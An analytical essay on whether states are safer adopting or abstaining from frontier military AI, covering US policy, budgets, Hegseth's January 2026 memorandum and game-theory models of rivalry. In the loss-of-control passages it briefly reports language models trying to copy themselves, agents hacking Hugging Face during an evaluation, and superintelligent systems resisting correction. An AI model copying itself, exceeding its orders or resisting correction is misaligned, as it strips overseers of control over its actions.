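# Adopting or abstaining from frontier military AI: which leaves a state safer?

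## What is being compared when a state adopts or abstains?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. In late 2026 these include the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, which write software, summarise documents, interpret images and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Armed forces have used narrower forms of AI for decades, mostly programs built for a single task, such as tracking an incoming missile, but they have only recently begun to use general-purpose models. Governments that adopt these models argue that falling behind a rival is more dangerous than the technology's faults. Critics answer that rushing to adopt them makes every state less safe, including the one in the lead.

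"Adopting" and "abstaining" each cover several courses of action. Adoption means putting AI into regular military use, not just researching or buying it. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some of the ten were still at an early stage, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), so not every project counts as an adoption. Abstention means declining to use AI for a particular military purpose, whether alone, for a time, or on condition that rivals do the same. The same army may therefore want AI in its payroll office but not in its missile batteries.

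### Military uses, ranked by consequence

The uses can be ranked by how much harm one undetected error could do and how little time people would have to catch it. This ranking does not account for how often errors occur.

Office work and logistics have the lowest stakes. The US Army has a chatbot that tells recruiters which waiver an applicant needs, and a wrong answer delays someone by an afternoon. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports an Army captain's claim that an AI agent cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. Even clerical uses can leak secrets. Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom gave the hypothetical case of a system with access to maintenance, supply, readiness and deployment records. If someone asked it which units would struggle over the next 60 days, it could produce an assessment of weaknesses that none of the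 records contained.

For intelligence, American agencies already use AI to find military objects in satellite images and video, and the Space Force wants it to tell disguised weapons from orbital debris, according to *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники*, a summary of the GAO review in the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty. When the AI makes a mistake, it misleads an analyst, who may still notice the error.

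Cyber operations rank higher because the software can act on its target directly, at machine speed, and may spread past it. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. In an October 2025 interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours, he said that attackers may gain an advantage in cyber operations just by tolerating more risk. A defender hesitates to run an unpredictable agent on his own network because it might lock out the staff.

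Decision-support systems for targeting rank above cyber operations. They give commanders information, target lists or recommended actions but do not fire weapons themselves. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System. The Marine Corps is also testing a network of AI agents to advise battalions and smaller units that have lost contact with their commanders. A person still decides, but perhaps in seconds and from a list they cannot check.

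An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Such weapons can be built without frontier AI. Scharre told interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that countries have had automated air and missile defences since at least the 1980s. A warship's crew switches on the automatic mode, and the system then detects and shoots down whatever comes in. The Patriot air-defence system, which did not use frontier AI either, was involved in friendly-fire incidents in 2003.

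Nuclear command is at the top. It covers the warning of an attack, the decision to retaliate and the transmission of the order. The weapons must always work when authorised and never otherwise, and either kind of error could be irreversible. No one can properly test a warning system either, because, as Scharre pointed out, there are no real surprise nuclear attacks to draw training data from.

The steps of this ladder are less separate than they look when the models are general-purpose. Grok became available to Pentagon staff for everyday unclassified work in August 2026. Two months earlier, court filings had shown that a government version of the same model ran inside Maven during that year's war with Iran. A state that wants to stop at a certain step has to restrict how it uses a model, because the same model can serve at several steps.

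### Four ways of abstaining

A state that abstains permanently rules out a use of military AI regardless of what other states do. Few writers on military AI recommend this for every use. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) described the dangers of military competition in AI at length but still concluded that the United States should compete, just as the dangers of nuclear weapons do not oblige it to disarm alone.

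Delayed abstention means waiting until the technology is reliable enough. Selective abstention means accepting some uses and refusing others. Plummer (2025), in *The Case for Caution*, combines the two. Plummer, a former senior defence official who now works for an advocacy group, would have the Pentagon use AI at once for intelligence, logistics, training and administration, but hold off on reorganising the forces around it. He would also keep any AI system out of a kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, until independent testers had tried to make it fail. He mentions a trial in which marines hid inside a cardboard box and approached an autonomous weapon without its sensors detecting them. His argument is about when to adopt, so it weakens as the systems improve. It also assumes that the United States can safely wait, which is disputed.

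Conditional abstention lasts only as long as rivals abstain too. It depends on verification, which means checking that the other parties are keeping the agreement, and software is hard to verify. Scharre told Rodriguez that one can count a rival's aircraft and tanks, but nobody can know whether the other side's swarming algorithm is better without fighting it.

The four carry different risks if the abstaining state has misjudged. A state can cut a delay short, though perhaps too late to matter in a war that has already begun. Permanent renunciation leaves a state exposed if the use it gave up turns out to be decisive. Under conditional renunciation, a state is exposed for as long as it fails to notice a rival's cheating.

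### Five kinds of risk

The net risk of a choice is the security dangers it adds for a state minus those it removes. Five kinds of danger matter here.

Adopters stress the danger of defeat or coercion by a rival, which need not involve a war. In Scharre's account of Taiwan, the danger depends on whether China's leaders come to believe that their technology would let them take the island and hold off the United States, and a false belief would be as damaging as a true one.

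Unintended escalation occurs when error, misreading or speed makes a conflict grow beyond what either side chose. In Scharre's example, a partly autonomous boat collides with another vessel in the South China Sea, and leaders then feel they must look strong. He doubts such an incident would lead to full-scale war unless somebody wanted one.

In an accident, the system fails at its own task, as in the Patriot incidents, and harms the owner's forces or bystanders, whether or not a conflict follows. In a loss of control over the AI, the system continues an action that its operators did not authorise and cannot readily stop. Scharre cited language models that had tried to copy themselves. In 2025 he thought they were too weak at software engineering to get far, but he expected that to change.

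*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in which each power deters its rivals from a bid for AI dominance by keeping their AI infrastructure open to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues present this as a source of stability. But it also exposes the state whose data centres are the targets to a new risk of preventive attack, which is an attack made to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. That risk grows as the state's AI development succeeds.

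A choice can reduce one of these risks for one state while increasing another for every state. Suppose that two hostile states, A and B, each require a person to approve every missile launch. In a crisis, each runs a 10% risk of defeat by surprise attack and a 1% risk of a war that neither wanted. Automatic launch would make a state harder to surprise and more able to beat its opponent, but it would also make false alarms deadlier for both. The numbers in this example are invented.

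| | Risk to A (defeat + unwanted war) | Risk to B (defeat + unwanted war) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither automates | 10 + 1 = 11% | 10 + 1 = 11% |
| Only A automates | 5 + 3 = 8% | 15 + 3 = 18% |
| Both automate | 10 + 6 = 16% | 10 + 6 = 16% |

A gains by adopting first. B, now at 18%, does better to adopt too. Both finish at 16%, worse than where they started, and neither can do better by reversing its decision alone, since that would put it at 18%. The result depends on the size of the shared risk. If automation added nothing to the chance of an unwanted war, both states would end where they began, except for the money they had spent.

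A security dilemma arises when a state's efforts to make itself safer leave others less safe, so they respond in kind. Robert Jervis gave the idea its standard form in 1978. Charles Glaser later pointed out that making a rival less secure may discourage it from attacking, and that the harm comes from how the rival responds. Advocates of adopting frontier military AI expect it to deter the rival, while critics expect the rival to respond in kind.

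Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect failure or unacceptable losses. Between nuclear powers, it rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Strategic stability means that no nuclear power has a strong reason to strike first or build up its forces quickly. Strengthening one side's deterrent can reduce stability. For example, a state that learned to locate its rival's hidden launchers would be more formidable, but the rival would have a reason to fire before losing them. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, argues that unless governments manage military AI carefully, it could increase instability by making forces more lethal, shifting the balance between attack and defence, and spreading capabilities to more actors.

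### Is the competition an arms race?

In an arms race, rivals build up or improve weapons faster than usual in response to each other. Scharre took a stricter definition from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace. Under that definition, the military spending of two or more countries must grow abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry, not domestic politics. The countries must also have roughly comparable strength and closely connected defence policies. Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5% a year after inflation normal; in an arms race, the rate exceeds 10% and may reach 20 or 25%.

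Scharre wrote that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions on rivalry and strength, but not the one on spending. Bloomberg Government had estimated American military research and development on AI at $5 billion in the 2020 fiscal year, roughly 0.7% of a budget of more than $700 billion. He added that AI is not a weapon and is more like electricity or the internal combustion engine. In the 2025 interview he put AI's share of the US defence budget at about 1% and called this "not even a priority". That figure also came from Bloomberg work, then a couple of years old, so it is hardly an independent estimate.

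This reasoning has a gap, because Wallace measured whole defence budgets, and a small share of a budget can still grow as fast as in an arms race. The American request for 2027 supports this point. The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, lists $102.5 billion for "next generation technology and autonomy" in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), or about 7% of a total of $1,450 billion. A narrower count, covering AI and joint command and control, is $58.5 billion, or about 4%, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology. That is more than ten times the estimate for 2020, though the two figures cover different things. An official told the defence publisher Janes that the whole budget would rise by 42%, compared with Wallace's threshold of 10%.

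These are requests, however. UA.News' *US Senate subcommittee proposes $1.1 trillion for defense in 2027* reported that Senate appropriators published their own bill before Congress had advanced the special package meant to carry the $102.5 billion. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* counts $6.2 billion in that bill for drones and defences against them, whereas the administration wanted $53.6 billion for its drone programme. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* reports that only $4.5 billion of the $53.6 billion would go to "collaborative autonomy", and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has described the investment in autonomous systems as a single outlay. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* calls its recommendation the largest annual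 discretionary investment in defence in US history in real terms, yet it comes to 3.22% of national output, well under the Cold War average. Wallace's test also requires both states to be spending at an abnormal rate, and American figures alone cannot show that China is.

Hatz notes that scholars who reject the "arms race" label for AI as a whole, including Scharre, accept that a technology race in AI could include an arms race in its military applications. Attack drones and targeting software are arms, or parts of arms, but AI in general is not. So the 2021 argument against the label holds for AI as a technology. For autonomous weapons, it was easier to defend in 2021 than it is now, and future budget votes will matter more than the definition of an arms race.

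Scharre prefers the term "adoption competition". He said in 2025 that the leading American laboratories may be six to twelve months ahead of the Chinese ones, but that this lead means nothing if the US military runs five or ten years behind the laboratories. The important question is which armed forces learn to use the models well.

### Who has adopted what by late 2026

The United States is the best-documented case. In a January 2026 memorandum, it declared that it would become an "AI-first" fighting force. Its most widespread use of AI is also the most basic. By May 2026, more than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel had used GenAI.mil, the department's own AI portal, and that month the department also announced agreements with seven companies for AI on classified systems (Good Morning America). The portal added ChatGPT for unclassified work on 31 August, after months of security testing (Tucker,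 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*), and Grok the same day (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). By September, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of its models, officials were moving all classified work off them and had begun to deploy frontier models tuned for military purposes (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

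At higher levels of adoption, Maven is in wartime use, and in September Hegseth announced a command for autonomous warfare. Oversight is more limited. KJZZ reported that of the ten officials the GAO surveyed, four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once fielded. The division that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten posts.

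For the other four countries, the public evidence comes more from analysts and less from official papers. An analyst told Good Morning America that Chinese weapons makers are developing lethal autonomous weapons and that Russia has already used some in Ukraine. Seven months earlier, Scharre said that the tens of thousands of drones at the Ukrainian front were mostly remotely controlled and did not work together. Both statements can be true if autonomous strikes are a small part of the drone war. On China, Scharre reported that the serving and former officers he talks to are sceptical of AI and want people to supervise it from "above the loop", as they put it. He worries more that a force that feels behind will skimp on testing.

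Ukraine has mainly adopted air and sea drones, most of them steered by people. Israel had missiles with some AI on board by 2014, and its military acknowledged in 2023 using a decision-support system called Habsora ("the Gospel") to recommend targets in Gaza.

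## Why do some governments see falling behind as the greater danger?

Officials who want faster adoption rarely set out their reasoning in full. Pieced together from their orders and remarks, it has five premises:

1. Rivals will adopt military AI whatever we do.
2. AI gives a large military advantage.
3. A state that falls behind will find it hard to catch up.
4. Weakness invites attack or coercion.
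5. The faults of early adoption are tolerable.

A government can accept some of these claims and still decide to wait. If the advantage is small, it loses little by abstaining. If latecomers catch up easily, it can let others find the systems' faults first. If rivals would hold back in return, it can offer them a deal. If the faults are serious enough, adoption makes the state less safe even when all the other claims are true.

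Most of the objections below come from three academic works, none of which is mainly about armed forces adopting AI models now on sale. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) extend the argument to superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability. They warn that a state that races could lose the race, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI. The two papers share two authors, so their agreement is not independent support. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, argues against the belief that countries must drop safety rules to win an AI race. He writes mainly about regulating AI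 companies.

### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

The clearest official statement of the case for seeing falling behind as the greater danger is a memorandum that Hegseth sent to senior Pentagon leaders and commanders on 9 January (Department of War, 2026). He described AI's transformation of warfare as a race and told the department that "speed wins". He also launched seven projects to set the pace, each with a single accountable leader and a first demonstration due within six months. They include the GenAI.mil portal and Agent Network, which develops AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

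Hegseth's central claim was that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers call a system aligned if it acts as its users or designers intend. Hegseth did not define the word, so "imperfect alignment" could cover anything from a chatbot that misreads an instruction to a targeting aid that recommends the wrong building.

Two of Hegseth's orders put the sentence into practice. The Chief Digital and AI Office, which coordinates the department's AI work, must agree a delivery schedule with suppliers that lets it deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. The department must also make this speed of deployment a primary criterion when it buys models. Hegseth argued that the department cannot work with models that are "months or years old", and he wanted rapid updates "across all echelons". The 30-day target therefore applies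 both to a payroll office and to a headquarters that chooses what to strike. In at least one case deployment has been slower, because ChatGPT went through months of security testing before it reached GenAI.mil.

Hegseth also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under the official in charge of research and engineering. The board can waive the department's own rules, but not laws passed by Congress. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes slow hiring and contracting, as well as testing, evaluation and certification, the steps most likely to reveal that a model does not do what its users intend. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is also a departmental rule, so in principle the board could waive it.

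Hegseth asserted his comparison of risks without arguing for it. The public text, which has a classified annex, does not estimate the harm that a month's or a year's delay would do or how often models fail, and it gives no example of either kind of loss. Orders seldom include proof, and commanders often have to weigh risks that nobody has measured. But Hegseth did order measurements of deployment speed, operational cycle time, usage and mission impact. He did not ask for a rate of errors or accidents, so the reports could show that the department had moved fast without showing whether it had been right to.

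### Premise 1: rivals will adopt whatever we do

In 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect military networks, began working with Mythos, an Anthropic AI model that is unusually good at finding software weaknesses. An unnamed person told the Financial Times that if nobody used Mythos to build attack agents, adversaries would find a way to build them anyway, according to 24 Канал's Russian-language summary of the newspaper's report, *АНБ применяет новую ИИ-модель Mythos против Ирана и Китая*.

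Chinese officials make a similar case. Abiri quotes Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in 2018 to seize the high ground in core AI technologies, and urging it in April 2025 to master advanced chips and foundational software. The computer scientist Gao Wen described AI in the *People's Daily* as a commanding height in the competition among major powers. China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, came closest to addressing military matters in July 2023, when he told the Security Council that AI might change how wars are fought. He accused "a certain developed country" of seeking "technological hegemony" and urged states to oppose the use of AI for military hegemony.

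American officials cite China's progress as a reason to hurry, while Chinese officials cite American dominance as a reason for self-reliance. But no Chinese official in these statements argued, as Hegseth did, that a slow force runs a greater risk than a force with faulty AI, and Zhang's warning could equally support restraint. Abiri cautions that outsiders cannot see Beijing's internal deliberations and have to infer its intentions from public messages and successive drafts of its rules.

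Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that no state is certain to race, and that racing makes a rival likelier to do so. The rival may conclude that it must race to avoid domination or, perhaps wrongly, that mutual restraint is impossible. In 2025 they saw no race to AGI under way, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers were releasing many leading models for anyone to download. Rendall and colleagues add that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd if it were in an all-out race. They also suspect that some American technology companies exaggerate the Chinese threat because they profit from policies meant to counter it.

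This objection is weaker against military adoption than against a race to AGI. Governments are spending heavily on military autonomy, and several armed forces already use AI in war. China could put targeting software in its brigades without pursuing superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, and many officials believe their rivals are.

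Their argument is stronger when applied to how quickly and carefully states adopt military AI. Even if a rival is certain to adopt some of it, the rival may not be certain to rush or skip testing. Scharre worried that China's military would skimp on testing if it felt behind, and American haste could add to that feeling. The premise that rivals will adopt military AI is therefore a good reason for a state not to renounce it permanently and alone, but a poor reason to drop safeguards.

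### Premise 2: AI gives a large military advantage

Hegseth wrote that AI-enabled warfare would "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade". Senior NSA officials had a more concrete concern when the Pentagon tried to remove Anthropic's products from its systems after a dispute over limits on their use. They objected that without Mythos, an Anthropic model, it would be far harder to find and repair weaknesses in the Pentagon's own networks (Sanger, Volz and colleagues, *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, New York Times, 2026). Current and former officials said that the model was also being tested for its ability to break into well-protected foreign networks. A recently departed senior official said that ending its use would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

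The phrase comes from one unnamed person, and the comparison is loose. Disarming alone means giving up a weapon that the other side keeps. But US experts put China about six months or less behind in developing the most advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, a retelling of the same story. If that is right, stopping in the summer of 2026 would have meant giving up a lead, which is bad but not the same as facing a better-armed enemy. The Pentagon was also changing supplier, not giving up AI. Its chief technology officer confirmed that 90% of its classified AI work had left Anthropic by September, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026).

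The official's point is most convincing for defence. If a rival will have a comparable model within six months, the NSA has about that long to repair the flaws such a model would find, and after that its head start is gone. This is a strong argument for using one kind of model for one purpose, whatever one thinks of autonomous weapons. It is a weaker argument for breaking into foreign networks, where a delay means a missed opportunity but leaves no American system exposed.

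The US government has not acted consistently on the argument either. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). At the time, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, was warning that frontier AI could speed up both cyberattacks and defence against them.

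Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum challenge a stronger version of the premise, that the winner of an AI race gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to take control over everyone else. They suggest that this may require being many steps ahead. If AI progress came in numbered levels, a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. They also cite Ding and Dafoe, who concluded from the history of general-purpose technologies that a state is unlikely to turn AI advances into military dominance quickly. On that view, military strength still depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, which software alone cannot build.

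An advantage far smaller than this can still decide a battle, so the objection does not show that adoption is pointless. In a footnote, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that AI would still bring substantial benefits in competition with other states even if it gave no decisive advantage. They add that losing the race would then be much less frightening, because the winner could not dominate the other states, which might catch up.

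Present military systems give nobody world domination, so that concession lowers the stakes on both sides of the argument. A state can fall behind in targeting software without losing its independence, and installing it doesn't amount to the kind of race that critics of AGI warn about most gravely. Judging how much advantage AI has actually given requires evidence from the battlefield, and neither Hegseth's memorandum nor the critics supply much of that.

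### Premise 3: a state that falls behind will find it hard to catch up

Hegseth told the department to treat its speed of learning and adoption as a decisive variable, and claimed that American forces have two decades of operational data that "no other military can replicate". If each round of use produces data and experience that improve the next, an early start grows into a large lead.

Abiri calls this the "durable lead assumption" and thinks the record of AI models contradicts it. On one public ranking, the best American model's margin over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China. Abiri attributes the narrowing to cheaper computing, companies publishing their models, and researchers taking their knowledge with them when they changed jobs.

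Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a state can lose its lead through theft. They report that experts generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, and that only level five would withstand a determined operation by a well-resourced state. A rival that copied a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, could erase much of the lead at once, though it would still need the skill to use and improve the model.

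If models spread this quickly, the leader cannot count on keeping its lead, and states that fall behind can catch up. Hegseth's own 30-day target supports this. If a model is out of date within months, a state that waits a year can install the current one when it starts. Hardware may be an exception, since US experts believe China is several years behind in producing the most advanced chips, according to Hindustan Times.

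However, a state that starts late cannot gain experience by downloading a model. It would lack staff who know when to distrust a model, records that software can read, and officers who have rebuilt their plans around AI. Scharre made this point about armed forces that are years behind the laboratories. The premise is therefore more plausible for organisations than for models.

A force can gain much of that experience in exercises, logistics and office work, where errors do little harm. Hegseth also ordered such experiments, and he put exercises that make no meaningful use of AI under budget review. The need to learn is a good reason to start low-risk uses early, but it does not by itself justify using an unreliable model in real strikes.

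### Premise 4: weakness invites attack or coercion

This premise is older than AI, and people who disagree about much else share it. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to give the Pentagon his company's models on the terms it wanted. In the same statement, reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic and the DoW*, he affirmed the "existential importance of using AI to defend the United States and other democracies". Amodei has an interest in the claim because he sells AI to governments, but he made it while risking the contract.

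In the near term, coercion is most likely to come through computer networks. Chinese hackers have penetrated American communications and infrastructure in two campaigns known as Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. Jen Easterly, who ran the US cyber defence agency under President Biden, told Sanger and colleagues that AI could amplify such capabilities. A state that could cut off its rival's electricity during a crisis would have leverage without using armed force. But both campaigns took place while the United States led the world in frontier AI, and that lead did not protect its networks. Defenders most need to find and repair the flaws in their networks.

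Growing stronger can also provoke an attack. Rendall and colleagues point out that states have started preventive wars when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage. They are cautious about predicting such a war over AI, because most leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction and the two countries closest to it have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine either attacking the other to stop what looks like harmless research. The danger would rise if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

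Current military systems are far from that point, so this objection is a weak reason to reject a recruiting chatbot or a planning tool. It would matter for a system that could find a rival's hidden nuclear launchers.

They also argue that two states with AI already in service may each believe they would win a war, because AI capability is hard to count and even its developers measure it poorly. This is a problem for states that adopt AI to deter an attack, since an attacker won't be deterred by strength it doesn't know about. Yet a state that reveals how it would break into an enemy's network helps the enemy fix the weakness. Drones, budgets and public exercises are easier to see, but much of the software that Hegseth wants to deploy might help the United States win a war without making anyone less likely to start one.

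### Premise 5: the faults of early adoption are tolerable

Hegseth's comparison of risks is plausible for some uses and not for others. A model that drafts supply requests badly wastes time, but its users will notice and correct the errors, so months of delay in adopting it could easily do more harm than the errors would. In nuclear command, a single error could do more harm than any delay. Hegseth made one comparison for the whole department, but it can only be judged right or wrong separately for each use.

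Some advocates of racing argue that a lead makes AI safer. In an influential 2024 essay, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that a country comfortably ahead could use part of its lead to make its systems safe. Rendall and colleagues answer that this works only if the leading government wants to use its lead that way, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. The memorandum supports them on this point, because Hegseth set a deadline for deploying new models but no condition under which the department should use its lead to slow down.

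Abiri questions whether dropping safeguards saves much time. He uses the term "low drag assumption" for the belief that rules slow developers enough to affect the race. He writes that companies report well-designed oversight can streamline their work, and that environmental standards did not destroy the car industry. Cars and commercial software are weak evidence about weapons, since testing an autonomous weapon in rain, smoke and jamming does take time. But the Barrier Removal Board could still usefully ask his question. For each rule it waives, it could record how many weeks the waiver saved and what kind of failure the rule was meant to catch.

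Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum developed the following argument with AGI in mind, but it does not depend on superintelligence. Testing makes an organisation safer only if the organisation can stop when a test goes badly. Faster development makes this worse, because doubling the speed halves the time researchers have to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Both points apply to a department with a 30-day deployment target and a board that can waive tests. Given the gaps in monitoring that the GAO found, the department may not discover a model's faults in use either.

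The gravest objection is that people could lose control of AI. Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals could resist correction and endanger human survival. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Their scenario requires systems far more capable than those militaries now use, and the survey measures opinion. According to Constantin, the Pentagon's chief technology officer publicly dismissed an Anthropic researcher's widely shared warning about AI in September.

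A smaller version of the danger already exists. Rendall and colleagues argue that current systems knowingly break the rules set for them, citing the investigations into OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation in July 2026. If an agent similarly exceeded its orders inside a foreign military network, its actions could look like a deliberate attack.

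Hegseth's comparison also leaves out how a rival might reason. Rendall and colleagues suggest that weaker states that are losing ground may be the most tempted to automate nuclear decisions. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic nuclear retaliation system, known as "dead hand", long before modern AI. If a losing state also concludes that falling behind is worse than imperfect alignment, it will accept faults in its weapons, and the leading state will be exposed to those faults too.

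## What does game theory say about adopting under rivalry?

Officials argue that a state should adopt military AI if its rival is going to. This takes the rival's behaviour as given, but the rival is reasoning about the state in the same way. Game theory is the mathematical study of such choices, where each party's best option depends on what the other does. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which neither party can do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can still be bad for both parties, as in the earlier invented missile example, where both states automated their launches and ended up less safe.

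### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Suppose two rival states each decide, once, whether to adopt a certain military use of AI. The figures are invented. If both abstain, each runs a 2% risk of catastrophe (defeat or an unwanted war) from their rivalry. If both adopt, that risk is 3%, because each has less time to correct a misreading. If only one adopts, its risk is 1% and the other's is 7%. Each adopter also adds an accident risk of a% for both states.

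| Accident risk added by each adopter | Both abstain | Both adopt | Lone adopter | Lone abstainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a% | 2% | 3 + 2a% | 1 + a% | 7 + a% |
| 0.5% | 2% | 4% | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| 2% | 2% | 7% | 3% | 9% |
| 5% | 2% | 13% | 6% | 12% |

State A can find its best choice by considering each of B's options. If B abstains, A's risk is 2% if it abstains and (1 + a)% if it adopts, so A should adopt only if a is below 1. If B adopts, A's risk is (7 + a)% if it abstains and (3 + 2a)% if it adopts, so A should adopt only if a is below 4. The same calculations apply to B.

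When a is below 1, each state does better by adopting, whatever the other does, so both adopt and finish at 3 + 2a, although they would have stayed at 2% if both had abstained. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which police question two suspects separately. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve longer than if both had kept silent. Assurances don't help here, because state A would do better by adopting even if it were certain that B would abstain. An agreement would have to change the payoffs, for instance through a penalty larger than a lone adopter's gain.

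When a is between 1 and 4, each state does best by abstaining if the other abstains and adopting if the other adopts. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts, but either can leave to catch a hare alone. Each would rather share the stag, but neither wants to be left waiting for it. Both abstaining and both adopting are equilibria, and assurance that the other state will abstain can determine which one the states reach. A doesn't need to be certain and should abstain if it thinks the chance that B will abstain is above (4 − a)/3. That threshold is about 97% when a is 1.1, 67% when a is 2, and 17% when a is 3.5.

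When a is above 4, each state is safer abstaining even if its rival adopts, so neither needs a treaty or inspections for abstaining to be the safer choice. If one state doesn't realize how dangerous the system is, the other's best move is to warn its rival of the danger.

Hegseth's claim that moving slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment fits both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, because in both games a state that expects its rival to adopt should adopt too. If the United States believed China would abstain, it would still want the system in a prisoner's dilemma but not in a stag hunt, where an offer of mutual restraint could therefore succeed.

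Mutual abstention is safer than mutual adoption in every row of the table, even for AI that never fails, because the example assumes that mutual adoption makes the rivalry more dangerous. An advocate of adoption could dispute that assumption. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose a race, acknowledge that future AI might help to monitor arms agreements and be less prone than people to misjudge an opponent. If mutual adoption lowered the rivalry risk to 1%, both states would be safer adopting whenever a was below 0.5. The real size of a has to be estimated from evidence about accidents, because game theory cannot determine it.

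### Repetition, unequal states and partial adoption

The example assumes that accidents hurt both states, but the dividing lines between the three cases would still be at 1 and 4 if an accident harmed only the state that caused it.

Repetition matters more, because it can give states a reason to keep a mutual pause even in a prisoner's dilemma, which is the game they face when a is 0.5. Suppose that the figures are annual. A state that breaks the pause lowers its risk from 2% to 1.5% until its rival notices and adopts too, after which each state's risk is 4% a year. If the rival reacts within a year, cheating lowers the state's risk by half a percentage point once, then raises it by two points every year afterwards. A state that cares about its future would therefore keep the pause, but only if its rival can detect cheating quickly and a year's head start does not settle the contest.

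States are also unequal. Suppose A is so strong that abstaining alone leaves it with a rivalry risk of 3% instead of 7%, while B is so weak that its rivalry risk is 5% when both abstain. With a at 1.5, A abstains whatever B does. B adopts because that cuts its total risk from 5% to 2.5%, and A's total risk ends up at 4.5%. B wants to make up for its other weaknesses and is not afraid of A's AI, so no assurance from A would change its mind. A would have to offer something else. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model such a bargain, in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side keeps the pact because doing so serves its own interests. When the rewards for leading are high, though, the bargain can prevent a race only for some sizes of gap between the two.

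A state can adopt AI for some uses and not others. The value of a differs between uses, from close to zero for a recruiting chatbot to perhaps well above 4 for a system that could launch nuclear weapons. A state can also adopt AI and spend longer testing it, an option the table leaves out.

Finally, states act on what they believe about a. Suppose a is really 2 but A's generals estimate it at 0.5. A will adopt regardless. B will expect this and adopt too, even though it understands the danger, so one government's optimism is enough to bring both to 7%.

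### Jervis's conditions

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. The dilemma is worst when attacking is easier and the two kinds of weapon look alike, because each state then has to fear the other's forces, whatever they are for, and may gain by striking first. When defending is easier and the weapons look different, a state can protect itself without alarming anyone. When defending is easier but the weapons look alike, a state can feel secure with fewer arms than its rival. When attacking is easier but the weapons look different, a peaceful state can show its intentions by not buying offensive weapons.

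In the invented example, an advantage for offence would mainly raise the lone abstainer's risk above 7%. If that risk rose to 10% and a was 2, A would have to be 83% sure that B would abstain before abstaining itself, up from 67%. If strong defences lowered the risk to 4%, the stag hunt would disappear, and each state would abstain whenever a was above 1.

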